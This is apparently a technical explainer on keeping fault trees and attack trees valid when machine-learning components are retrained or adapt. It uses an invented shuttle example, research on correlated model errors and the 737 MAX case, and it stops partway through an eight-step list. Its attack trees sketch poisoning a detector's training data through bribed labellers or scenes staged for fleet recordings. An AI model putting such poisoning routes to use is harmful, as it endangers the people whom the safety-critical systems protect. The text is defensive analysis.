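# Keeping fault trees and attack trees valid when a machine-learning system is retrained or adapts

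## Fault trees, attack trees and systems that learn

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as a collision or an explosion, back to the combinations of component failures that can cause it. An attack tree does the same for security, with an attacker's goal as the root and the steps that lead to it as branches. These steps may be alternatives or may have to be carried out together. Engineers use both kinds of tree to find the weak points of a design and, where they have data, to quantify the risk.

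Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015). *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that NASA dropped quantitative risk analysis after an early calculation gave the Apollo project a very low probability of success, and returned to it only after the Challenger accident in 1986. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the US aviation and nuclear regulators among those that require fault trees, along with ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

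Attack trees came after fault trees and borrowed their form. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss proposed in 1991, and the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though many writers credit only Bruce Schneier, whose article appeared a year later.

Fault trees and attack trees both describe a system whose parts the analyst knows. That assumption is harder to meet when a component has learned its behaviour from data, because each new version of the model can mean that the tree no longer describes the system in operation.

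### The parts of a fault tree

Consider an automated shuttle that must brake for a person ahead. It has a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), each with its own learned detector, and it brakes if either detector finds the person. The shuttle is invented and all its figures are illustrative; it will serve as the running example. For release 1, the first version on the road, the fault tree looks like this, with probabilities per encounter with a person:

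- **Shuttle does not brake for a person ahead** (OR)
  - Both detectors miss the person (AND)
    - Camera detector misses: 0.01
    - Lidar detector misses: 0.02
  - Brake fault: 0.00001

The event at the root is the *top event*. The three leaves are *basic events*, which the analyst doesn't break down further. Each gets a probability, though in an attack tree a leaf may have a cost or a score instead. Any event between the root and the leaves, such as the miss by both detectors here, is an *intermediate event*. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. Many trees also use a voting gate, which requires at least k of its N inputs. The tree for a shuttle that braked on a majority vote of three detectors would need a voting gate, since misses by any two would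 keep the shuttle from braking.

The same event can be an input to several gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga draw a fault tree for a computer whose two redundant processors share a single power supply, so the supply's failure appears in both branches. Such a tree is strictly a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops, and calculations have to account for the repeated event.

Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only one top event, so a shuttle that brakes violently for a plastic bag needs a different tree. The tree also includes only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. Every event in it is binary, meaning that it either happens or does not. This is natural for a broken valve, but a learned detector gives graded output, so someone has to decide whether finding a person a second late, or with low confidence, counts as a miss. Changing that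 threshold changes the 0.01 figure, even if the model stays the same.

The leaf "camera detector misses" also differs from a broken valve because the camera and detector are working as built, but the detector is bad at some scenes, such as people in fog. A weakness of this kind, in a component that works as built, is a *deficiency*. Fault trees can include deficiencies, since the NASA handbook counts software errors and human errors among the possible faults, but the usual hardware method of looking up a part's failure rate does not work for them.

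### Minimal cut sets

A *cut set* is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it would do the same. The shuttle has two minimal cut sets: {camera misses, lidar misses} and {brake fault}. All three basic events together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one.

In a larger tree, analysts find the minimal cut sets with Boolean algebra. They write each gate as an expression, substitute downwards from the top, and multiply out until only basic events remain. A AND (B OR C) becomes (A AND B) OR (A AND C), which gives the cut sets {A, B} and {A, C}. If one resulting set contains another, they discard the larger. The two expressions correspond to different but equivalent trees, so a system has no single correct fault tree, although equivalent trees share the same minimal cut sets.

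This list is useful even before anyone has numbers to put in it. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, like the shuttle's brakes. A cut set of similar parts may have a *common cause*, one condition that makes several basic events happen together. The handbook's example is a set of identical valves that share a manufacturing defect. No algorithm can find common causes from the tree alone, because they depend on things outside it. Ruijters and Stoelinga leave the search to experts and describe it as "quite informal". When the experts find a common cause, they add it as a basic event and replace each leaf it affects with an OR gate over the common cause and that leaf's separate failure.

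Some fault trees have had more than a million minimal cut sets, and software then leaves out those with a probability below some cutoff, such as 10⁻¹². This is sensible for a fixed system, but when the leaf probabilities change, a set that was left out may rise above the cutoff.

### Calculating the top event

If the events below a gate are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, two rules carry the numbers upwards:

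- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The event above an OR gate does not happen only if none of the events below it happens, so its probability is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each lower event does not happen. For the shuttle, the AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The OR gate gives 1 − (0.9998 × 0.99999) = 0.000209998, or about 0.00021, which is roughly one failure in 4,800 encounters. The two detectors account for about 95 per cent of that.

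Fault-tree software often takes a shorter route. It multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results:

P(top event) ≈ sum over all minimal cut sets of (product of the basic-event probabilities in the set)

For the shuttle that is 0.0002 + 0.00001 = 0.00021, which is close enough to the exact figure for any practical purpose. This method is called the *rare-event approximation* because it is accurate only when the events are rare. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate for basic-event probabilities below 0.1 and advise a more exact method once the sum exceeds 0.1. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example in which ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, add up to 1, a certain failure, when the true value is 0.65.

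Repeated events cause a different error. If both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1, the output also has probability 0.1, but applying the product rule gate by gate gives 0.01. Working from minimal cut sets removes the duplicate within each set. For an exact total, analysts can convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on whether each basic event has happened, so that no combination is counted twice.

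Adding the probabilities of the cut sets overestimates the risk, since it counts overlaps between them more than once. Multiplying probabilities within a cut set can underestimate the risk, and by far more. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which reduces to the simple product only if A doesn't change the probability of B. If the lidar missed every person whom the camera missed, the AND gate would give 0.01 instead of 0.0002, fifty times as much, with both miss rates unchanged. The low figure for release 1 therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is the hardest part of the calculation to check.

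The kind of probability assigned to a leaf also matters. The handbook allows four: the probability of failure over a time interval, the probability of occurrence over a time interval, the probability that a component is out of service, and a plain event probability. The shuttle's figures are plain event probabilities, each for one encounter. A brake supplier is more likely to quote a failure rate λ per hour, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) over t hours if the rate is constant. The analyst has to convert this to a probability per encounter before using it alongside a detector's miss rate.

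### Schneier's attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) starts with the example of a physical safe. The attacker's goal is to open it, by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for it to be installed improperly. Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it, so these two steps are joined by an AND node.

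An analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. Costs are more informative. Under Schneier's rule, an AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker has to pay for every step, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one of them.

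The shuttle's attack tree has a goal close to the top event of its fault tree. Costs are in thousands of dollars and, again, purely illustrative:

- **Shuttle ignores an obstacle** (OR): 80
  - Swap the model in the vehicle (AND): 60 + 40 = 100
    - Break into the vehicle network: 60
    - Replace the model: 40
  - Corrupt the training data (AND): 50 + 30 = 80
    - Bribe a labeller, someone who marks people and objects in the training images: 50
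    - Get the false labels past review: 30

The cheapest attack costs 80 and goes through the training data. Each AND branch corresponds to a minimal cut set, which is a set of steps that achieves the goal only if none is left out. Security papers tend to call this set an attack vector or an attack.

Under the minimum rule, making the cheapest attack more expensive raises the cost of the goal only up to the cost of the next cheapest attack. In Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If that person is paid more, so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the goal rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to another method (Schneier presumes hired thugs). Similarly, the shuttle's operator could raise the cost of bribery by 20, which would raise the cost of the goal from 80 to 100. Further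 spending against bribery would be wasted until the vehicle network is also harder to enter.

Costs mean little without an idea of who is attacking. Schneier suggests that organised crime can afford expensive attacks, whereas bored graduate students will usually stop short of bribery and blackmail. An attacker who cannot reach any of the shuttle's labellers faces a cost of 100. Schneier also looks for unexpected weak points. In his tree for the e-mail encryption program PGP, the length of the encryption key hardly matters, although people worried about it, because recording the victim's keystrokes is so much easier.

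He notes that leaf values change as attacks become easier and as analysts learn more, and he advises recalculating the nodes after a system modification to see how the goal is affected. Recalculation only covers attacks already in the tree. To find others, he suggests giving the tree to another person to add nodes, and repeating this as necessary, possibly over several months.

In attack trees, probabilities are harder to handle than costs. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, point out that an OR gate in a fault tree takes the probability that at least one input occurs, while in an attack tree it takes the largest probability among the inputs. With two alternatives that succeed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the fault-tree rule gives 0.28 and the attack-tree rule gives 0.2. Both rules are valid, and Kordy and colleagues describe work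 by Yager that ties the choice to the attacker's behaviour. A rule like the fault-tree one suits an attacker who can try every option until one works, and the maximum suits an attacker who tries only the most promising option. Anyone who merges the two kinds of tree therefore has to specify which attacker they mean.

Some researchers prefer to avoid probabilities altogether. Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees to computer security in 2003, thought it "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events" (quoted by Kordy and colleagues). Component failures happen often enough to count, but attackers choose what to do and adapt to what they find. A cost estimate avoids part of this difficulty because it covers only the effort an attack takes, not whether anyone will try it.

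### Order, countermeasures and mixed trees

Plain gates ignore the order of failures, which sometimes determines whether the system fails. In the NASA handbook's example, a switch brings in a standby unit when the primary unit fails. The system is lost if the switch fails before the primary unit does, but not if it fails after the changeover. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates for such sequences, spares, and components that become unusable when another one fails. Software solves these trees by tracking the system's states over time.

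Attack trees have a similar extension, an AND whose steps must come in a fixed order. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) note in *Beyond 2014* that Schneier's own examples assume such an order without marking it, since an attacker must reach a hard drive before reading a file on it. The shuttle's network intruder must also take steps in order. The order doesn't affect the cost of an attack, but it does affect the time, because sequential steps take the sum of their times while parallel steps take only as long as the longest one.

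*Attack-defence trees*, which Kordy and co-authors introduced in 2010, add the defender's actions to attack trees. A node can have a countermeasure attached, and the attacker can counter that in turn. For instance, a signature check on model files might block the step "replace the model" until the attacker steals the signing key.

*Attack-fault trees* combine accidental failures and deliberate attacks in a single tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person, either because a rotor is damaged or because the drone loses control of its trajectory. Lost messages can cause that loss of control, and an attacker can cause the message loss by flooding the channel. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) gives a small abstract case with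 two component failures, C₁ and C₂, and two attack steps, A₁ and A₂. The top event occurs if C₁ and A₁ both occur, or if at least two of A₁, A₂ and C₂ do, so the minimal cut sets are {C₁, A₁}, {A₁, A₂}, {A₁, C₂} and {A₂, C₂}. Each includes at least one attack step, so a team that considered only accidents would have found this system safe.

Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen formalisms for joint safety and security analysis, including attack-fault trees and component fault trees (which divide a large tree into one piece per component). All of them merged existing constructs, and none added a new one to model how safety and security measures can conflict, as when a locked door keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire.

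### Systems that learn

A *learning-enabled system* is a system in which at least one component's behaviour was learned from data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in this sense and is one of the few works that connect fault trees to measured properties of learned components. Most of the rules above come from conventional hardware and computer systems, and applying them to learned components rests largely on the inference that their logic carries over. It does, because an AND gate works the same way whatever caused a detector to miss, but it is doubtful whether numbers will be available for the leaves.

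Dong and colleagues use quantitative fault trees, together with a systematic search for hazards, to break a safety target for the whole system down into requirements on its learned components. This reverses the shuttle calculation. Starting from a limit for the top event, one subtracts the brakes' share and divides by the lidar's miss rate to get the miss rate that the camera may have. To check whether a classifier meets its requirement, they estimate the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. They tried their methods in case studies on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

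Under that definition, the probability in a leaf such as "camera detector misses: 0.01" depends on both the model and the streets where it is used, and either can change without the other. The assessment method also assumes a pre-trained model, so each new version needs a new estimate.

A *model update* is any replacement or change of a learned component, whether by retraining, fine-tuning or learning in operation. *Runtime reconfiguration* is different because it can leave every model unchanged.

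| Change | What happens | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers fit the model again on new or corrected data, often from scratch | A new camera detector, trained on a larger set of night scenes |
| Fine-tuning | Developers take the existing model and train it further, usually on a smaller and more specific data set | Extra training on images from one town |
| Learning in operation | The model's parameters change while the system is in service | Each day's recordings shift the camera detector slightly |
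| Runtime reconfiguration | The system changes which components run, or how they connect, while it operates | In heavy rain the shuttle switches off the camera and relies on the lidar |

For whoever maintains the tree, the practical difference is mainly when they can check the system. Retraining and fine-tuning normally produce a new version that engineers can test before it goes on the road. When a system learns in operation, engineers have no such opportunity unless the designers build in a pause, and the 0.01 figure may drift between inspections.

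Runtime reconfiguration can happen within a single trip, and it affects the gates before it affects the leaves. With the camera off, the shuttle no longer has two detectors that must both miss, so the AND gate disappears and the lidar's miss probability of 0.02 feeds directly into the OR gate. The total becomes about 0.02, nearly a hundred times the release 1 figure, even if the lidar is no worse in rain than in sunshine.

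## How a model update makes a tree wrong

The tree obviously has to change when the shuttle switches off its camera. The need for a change is harder to see after most model updates. A retrained detector has the same name and connections as the one it replaces, so the old tree still seems to describe the vehicle.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai describe this problem for *assurance cases* in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). An assurance case is a structured argument that developers use to convince regulators and others that they can rely on a system. Developers usually write the argument before deployment, under assumptions about the environment and the system's behaviour. If the system then learns or adapts in operation, the case can become invalid even though a regulator has already accepted it. Fault trees and attack trees go out of date for the same reason. The gates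 and arithmetic in such a *stale tree* may still be correct.

### Four kinds of change

An update can make a tree wrong in four ways, and a single update may do so in several of them at once.

| What changes | Example in the shuttle | What is wrong with the old tree |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a leaf | The new camera detector misses 0.005 of people instead of 0.01 | One number is out of date |
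| The dependence between leaves | Developers train both detectors on the same recordings | Each number may be right, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer |
| The structure | A map can now overrule the detectors | An event or a gate is missing |
| The meaning of the top event | The operator moves the shuttle to faster streets | The tree describes a different accident from the one that now matters |

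Leaf values are the easiest to keep current, because developers normally measure a new model's error rate before they release it. But an average error rate can hide worse performance in some conditions. For example, a new detector may miss fewer people overall but more people in fog, so a tree with a separate leaf for fog would need that leaf's value raised and the value for other conditions lowered.

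Dependence between failures is harder to notice. If separate teams test the camera and lidar detectors, both can report correct miss rates without learning how often both detectors miss at the same time.

Structural changes include new inputs, outputs, data sources and tools. Suppose the shuttle has a language model that answers passengers' questions. As long as it can only produce text, it does not belong in a tree about collisions. If an update gives it a tool for changing the route or opening the doors, its mistakes can hurt people, and anyone who can type a message to it becomes a possible attacker.

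### Release 2: both detectors improve and the risk rises

For release 2, the developers retrain both of the shuttle's detectors on one shared collection of recordings. Each detector now misses half as often as before, the camera detector with a probability of 0.005 and the lidar detector with 0.01. Someone enters these figures in the old tree and recalculates:

- Both detectors miss: 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005
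- Total with the brake fault: 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.00006

Release 1 had a total of 0.00021, so the shuttle appears to be three and a half times safer.

However, the shared recordings contain few people in wheelchairs, and both detectors have learned to recognise them badly. The lidar detector now misses in 20 per cent of the encounters where the camera detector does. The product rule needs that conditional figure in place of the lidar's overall miss rate:

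- Both detectors miss: 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001
- Total with the brake fault: about 0.00101

That is one failure in about 990 encounters, nearly five times the release 1 figure. If only the tree's leaf values are updated, its total is about 17 times too low. Even if the lidar detector missed just 4 per cent of the people whom the camera detector missed, rather than 20 per cent, the joint miss probability would be 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0002, the same as in release 1, and the retraining would have gained nothing.

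Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why such a small overlap matters. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The AND gate calculates the first term and omits the second. In release 2, the first term is 0.00005, so the second must account for the remaining 0.00095, which takes a correlation of only about 0.135. A correlation of just over 0.02 would cancel the benefit of retraining. When errors are this rare, the product of the two rates is so small that even a weak correlation makes the second term larger than the first.

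Two detectors cannot both miss more often than the better one misses, so the probability that both miss in release 2 is at most 0.005, whatever the dependence. An analyst who knows nothing about the overlap can therefore use about 0.005 as a safe upper bound on the total, but this is no lower than it would be with the better detector alone.

If the analyst redraws the shared weakness as a common cause with its own leaf, that leaf needs a probability of about 0.00096 to reproduce the release 2 figures. The leaf is then a minimal cut set with one member and accounts for about 95 per cent of the total risk. In release 1, almost all of the risk came from two separate misses coinciding by chance.

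### Evidence that models share errors

The 20 per cent is invented, but real detectors' misses overlap by at least as much. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same driving scenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent and the lidar detector missed 39.8 per cent. These rates are high partly because the count includes objects more than 50 metres away. Both detectors missed 31.2 per cent of the objects, compared with the roughly 21 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

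Distance explains some of this, since a faraway object is hard for both sensors to detect, but Cao and colleagues found more joint misses than independence would predict in every distance band. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent. Both missed 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The lidar detector therefore missed about 28 per cent of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed, which is the kind of figure the shuttle's tree needs. Cao and colleagues also searched for combinations of conditions associated with joint misses. Both detectors missed distant pedestrians who returned few laser pulses 82 per cent of the time, so an analyst could reasonably draw that combination as a common cause.

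These two detectors use different sensors, and the study does not separate the effect of shared training data from that of hard scenes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, examined models with a common ancestry. They ran seven detectors on the same images from a driving simulator and counted the misses and false detections that each pair shared. One detector from the YOLO family got about 19 per cent of objects wrong by itself. When they paired it with another YOLO version, both were wrong on about 15 per cent, so the second model could correct few of the first one's errors. When they paired it with FCOS, a detector of a different design, the shared errors fell to about 8 per cent.

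A different design does not guarantee a low overlap in errors, though. Nagao and Machida found that SSD, another, less accurate non-YOLO detector, shared 14 to 16 per cent of errors with the YOLO models. SSD and FCOS had the lowest overlap of any pair, about 7 per cent. Anyone choosing a second detector therefore needs to measure its error overlap with the first.

Researchers have tested far more language models than detectors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third for random guesses. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer agreed more, as did models with the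 same architecture on the larger leaderboard, where architecture data were available. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors, so a team that improves two redundant models at once may make their errors more alike. However, these results describe which wrong answer two models give once both have failed, whereas a fault tree needs how often both fail.

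Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of language models would both accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim differed little, at 9.8 per cent within a family and 8.9 per cent across families. With another type of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families. The researchers attribute this to the models' individual error rates, which they say mattered more than the correlation.

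This conclusion does not carry over directly to the shuttle, whose errors are much rarer. If the same two correlations applied to release 2, going from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint miss probability by more than a quarter, from about 0.0026 to 0.0019. Diversity would be worth having there, though the shuttle's errors would still be far from independent.

The overlap also occurs in programs that models write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 48 versions of a program written by coding agents. The agents differed in the model, the programming language and the software around the model. Several versions failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. A team that asks several agents for a backup program and multiplies the programs' failure rates would therefore make the same mistake as the shuttle's analyst.

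A common cause can also arise without training. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software that combines sensor data often relies on the sensors' faults being independent. This is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves the radar unaffected. It can fail when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the sensors' outputs are combined. An update to the shuttle's data handling could therefore make the two detector leaves dependent without changing either model.

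Better models can also make a better pair. When Cao and colleagues replaced weaker detectors with stronger ones, the share of objects that both detectors missed fell. None of these studies followed one pair through a joint retraining to see whether the overlap in their failures grew. Release 2 is therefore a plausible outcome, but not the expected one. Still, the product rule gave the wrong answer for detectors, language models and programs, and it nearly always underestimated the chance of joint failure, so anyone who wants to multiply the failure probabilities should have to justify doing so.

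### Release 3: a new input and a cheaper attack

In release 2, the shuttle keeps braking for pictures of people on posters. For release 3, the developers give the braking software a map of the posters along the route and let it ignore any detection at those places. They don't change either detector.

If the map is wrong, the shuttle may ignore a real person whom both detectors have found. The probability of that is 0.0003 per encounter, and the tree becomes:

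- **Shuttle does not brake for a person ahead** (OR): 0.00131
  - Both detectors miss the person: 0.001
  - Wrong map suppresses the detection: 0.0003
  - Brake fault: 0.00001

The wrong map is a new minimal cut set with a single member, and further work on the existing leaves would not reveal it. Even if the detectors never missed anyone, the total would still be 0.00031, which is worse than the total for release 1 with its mediocre detectors. Tests of the detectors alone would pass because the detectors have not changed.

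The attack tree changes for a different reason. From release 3 onwards, the operator retrains the detectors on recordings from its own fleet. An attacker no longer needs to reach a labeller or break into a vehicle, and can stage misleading scenes on the pavement while the shuttles drive past and record them. Costs are in thousands of dollars, as before:

- **Shuttle ignores an obstacle** (OR): 7
  - Swap the model in the vehicle (AND): 60 + 40 = 100
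  - Corrupt the training data through a labeller (AND): 50 + 30 = 80
  - Corrupt the training data through the fleet (AND): 5 + 2 = 7
    - Feed false data to passing shuttles: 5
    - Wait for the next retraining: 2

The cost of the cheapest attack falls from 80 to 7. Every figure in the old tree is still correct, but the tree now overstates the attacker's cost more than elevenfold. The operator may have been planning to pay for stricter checks on labellers, which would no longer raise the cost of reaching the goal. The likely attackers have also changed, because Schneier's bored graduate students could probably carry out the new attack. An attacker might also tamper with the map, so the tree needs another branch, which could lower the minimum cost further but could not raise it.

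The new branch came from how the operator collects training data, not from any change in the vehicle. An analyst who drew the attack tree's boundary around the vehicle would therefore have had no reason to examine data collection.

### When the top event no longer means the same thing

Good test results tend to change how people use a system. Suppose the operator is pleased with the new detectors and raises the shuttle's speed from 15 to 30 kilometres an hour. If the shuttle detects a person one second late, it now travels about eight metres further before braking, instead of about four. Some late detections that used to be harmless now lead to collisions. The top event is still worded "shuttle does not brake for a person ahead", but it now has to mean "does not brake in time", and the miss rates need to be measured again under that definition.

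Exposure can change too. The shuttle's figures are all per encounter, so a new route with ten times as many pedestrians brings ten times as many failures a day, even if the tree's total stays at 0.00131. An operator whose safety target is in accidents per year has to multiply that total by the yearly number of encounters on the new route before comparing it with the target.

A better model may create danger even if no component performs worse. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which examines how that road-vehicle standard applies to machine learning, discusses drivers who stop monitoring an automated function because they believe it is smarter than it is. Automation can also erode the skills drivers need when they have to take over. ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, and the paper recommends broadening the definition to cover this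 kind of harm. If an attendant rode in the shuttle with a stop button, "attendant does not react" would be a leaf of the tree, and its value could rise because the detectors had improved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX describe in detail how a safety assessment did not keep up with a change in control logic. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional and involved no learning, so the case applies to learned components only by analogy.

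When a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. After two crashes killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

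According to the panel, Boeing first designed MCAS for turns at high speed. Revision C of the software requirements had only high-speed values in its lookup table, and Boeing analysed that revision for single and multiple failures. During flight tests, Boeing added low-speed values, creating Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment for low speed.

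*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, records that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the March 2016 decision to revise MCAS, and that Boeing left the hazard in the same class, "major". But the simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not reproduce a wrong sensor reading that would set off MCAS, or the other alerts that would accompany it. On the accident flights, one faulty reading set off MCAS and the other alerts together, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

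In fault-tree terms, the sensor fault was a common cause, because it triggered the unwanted nose-down command and filled the cockpit with warnings that made a quick correction less likely. A tree that multiplied the probabilities of "MCAS activates wrongly" and "pilots do not correct it in time" as if the two events were independent would have had the same flaw as the shuttle's tree in release 2.

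The panel's account also includes a case similar to release 3. Boeing's analysis of angle-sensor failures covered a single worst case, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. With MCAS installed, however, one wrong sensor was enough to move the stabiliser. This new single event was missed because attention was on the old two-event combination, so it is worth recomputing the minimal cut sets after a change even if the worst outcome is the same.

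Some of the people who needed to know about the change also did not hear about it. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not know, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* adds that a revised hazard assessment in 2016 rated the event catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in four seconds and did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA. In a later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process,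 but that the FAA did not fully understand the MCAS assessments until after the first crash.

The reviews identify many weaknesses and do not attribute the crashes to an outdated assessment alone. For someone who maintains a tree, the most instructive detail may be how small the change looked. Boeing added values to a lookup table, which is perhaps conventional software's closest equivalent to loading new weights into an existing network.

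### Does a learned component fail in a new way?

An argument by Salay and colleagues suggests that all this calls for less new work than it seems. They accept that machine learning has faults of its own, for instance in the training set or the learning algorithm. But they argue that any such fault raises the component's error rate, and that the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, as are most failures of ordinary software. They conclude that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of other software, and that the existing recommendations of ISO 26262 apply.

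On the logic of the tree, this is right, since "camera detector misses" means the same thing before and after retraining. Retraining leaves the structure intact if four conditions hold:

- The new model takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs, with the same meanings.
- The rest of the system uses those outputs as it did before.
- The model gains no new connections, tools or permissions.
- Each leaf stands for the output of a whole component, and not for something inside the network.

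For an attack tree to stay valid, the data must also reach the model by the same route as before. The shuttle's switch to fleet recordings would violate this condition even if the resulting model were identical to the old one.

The condition about whole components comes from a limit that Salay and colleagues set out. Some developers train one network to go straight from raw sensor data to steering commands. Parts of such a network may seem to handle lanes or pedestrians, but retraining on a slightly different data set can rearrange those parts arbitrarily. If an analyst gave each part a leaf, the leaves could refer to nothing in the next version. Salay and colleagues advise against encouraging this end-to-end design under ISO 26262, which presupposes a stable hierarchy of components. They also note that training can give a different result even when the data stay the same, which makes it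 difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

Release 2 meets all the conditions for an intact structure, yet its tree was still wrong by a factor of 17. The argument about wrong outputs considers one component at a time, so it doesn't establish whether two components go wrong together. Salay and colleagues propose redundant pedestrian recognisers with both different models and different training sets, so that disagreement between them can reveal a failure. The shuttle's developers gave up the separate training sets when they pooled their recordings. If they had kept the data apart, their old analysis would have carried over much better, though they would still have had to test the actual pair to confirm it.

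### Are failure trees the wrong tool for software?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and others who use the method argue that software does what its developers wrote and does not wear out or break. In their view, accidents involving software mostly come from mistaken requirements or from unsafe interactions between components that each work as specified. If so, a leaf marked "software fails" with a probability explains nothing and may give false comfort.

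STPA starts from a diagram of which parts of the system, including people, control which others. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could arise.

MCAS is a strong example of this view. On the accident flights, it pushed the nose down in response to a high sensor reading, as its designers intended. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that techniques for conventional, simpler systems "may not provide adequate safety coverage for complex systems", and named MCAS as a function at risk of design errors and unintended effects.

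The complaint is weaker for a learned detector. A mistaken requirement has no natural failure rate, but developers can estimate, within statistical limits, what fraction of people a detector misses. A leaf for "camera detector misses" therefore refers to something measurable, even though nothing in the detector has broken. STPA also has no rule for combining such figures. Releases 1 and 2 have the same control diagram and the same dangerous case, a missing brake command. A careful analyst might well list shared training data as a possible cause, but would need a probability calculation to find that the risk had grown nearly fivefold.

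The critics are right that a fault tree offers little help in finding new events, though it can include them once somebody has thought of them. In release 3, the braking software follows the map exactly as its developers intended, and the danger comes from the combination. The STPA question "when would it be dangerous to ignore a detection?" leads to that event almost at once. So it makes sense to use STPA to look for new events after an update, and the fault tree to combine them and work out how much each one matters. This is an inference from how the two methods work. It also doesn't remove the maintenance problem, because an STPA diagram drawn for release 2 has no map in it either.

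## Building a fault tree that can absorb model updates

The shuttle's developers could hardly have foreseen the poster map when they drew the tree for release 1. They could, however, have drawn the tree so that a new detector, a shared set of recordings or a switched-off camera would each affect one marked place in it. That takes eight steps, each with a choice to make:

1. Define the top event. Does late braking count, and at what speeds and on which routes?
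2. Draw a boundary around each component. Does the learned detector include the software that filters its output?
3. Name the failures that can cross each boundary. Is one missed camera frame a failure, or only a run of them?
4. Split each component into leaves. Is one overall miss rate enough, or do fog and darkness need their own?
5. Find the causes that components share. Which of them need a leaf?
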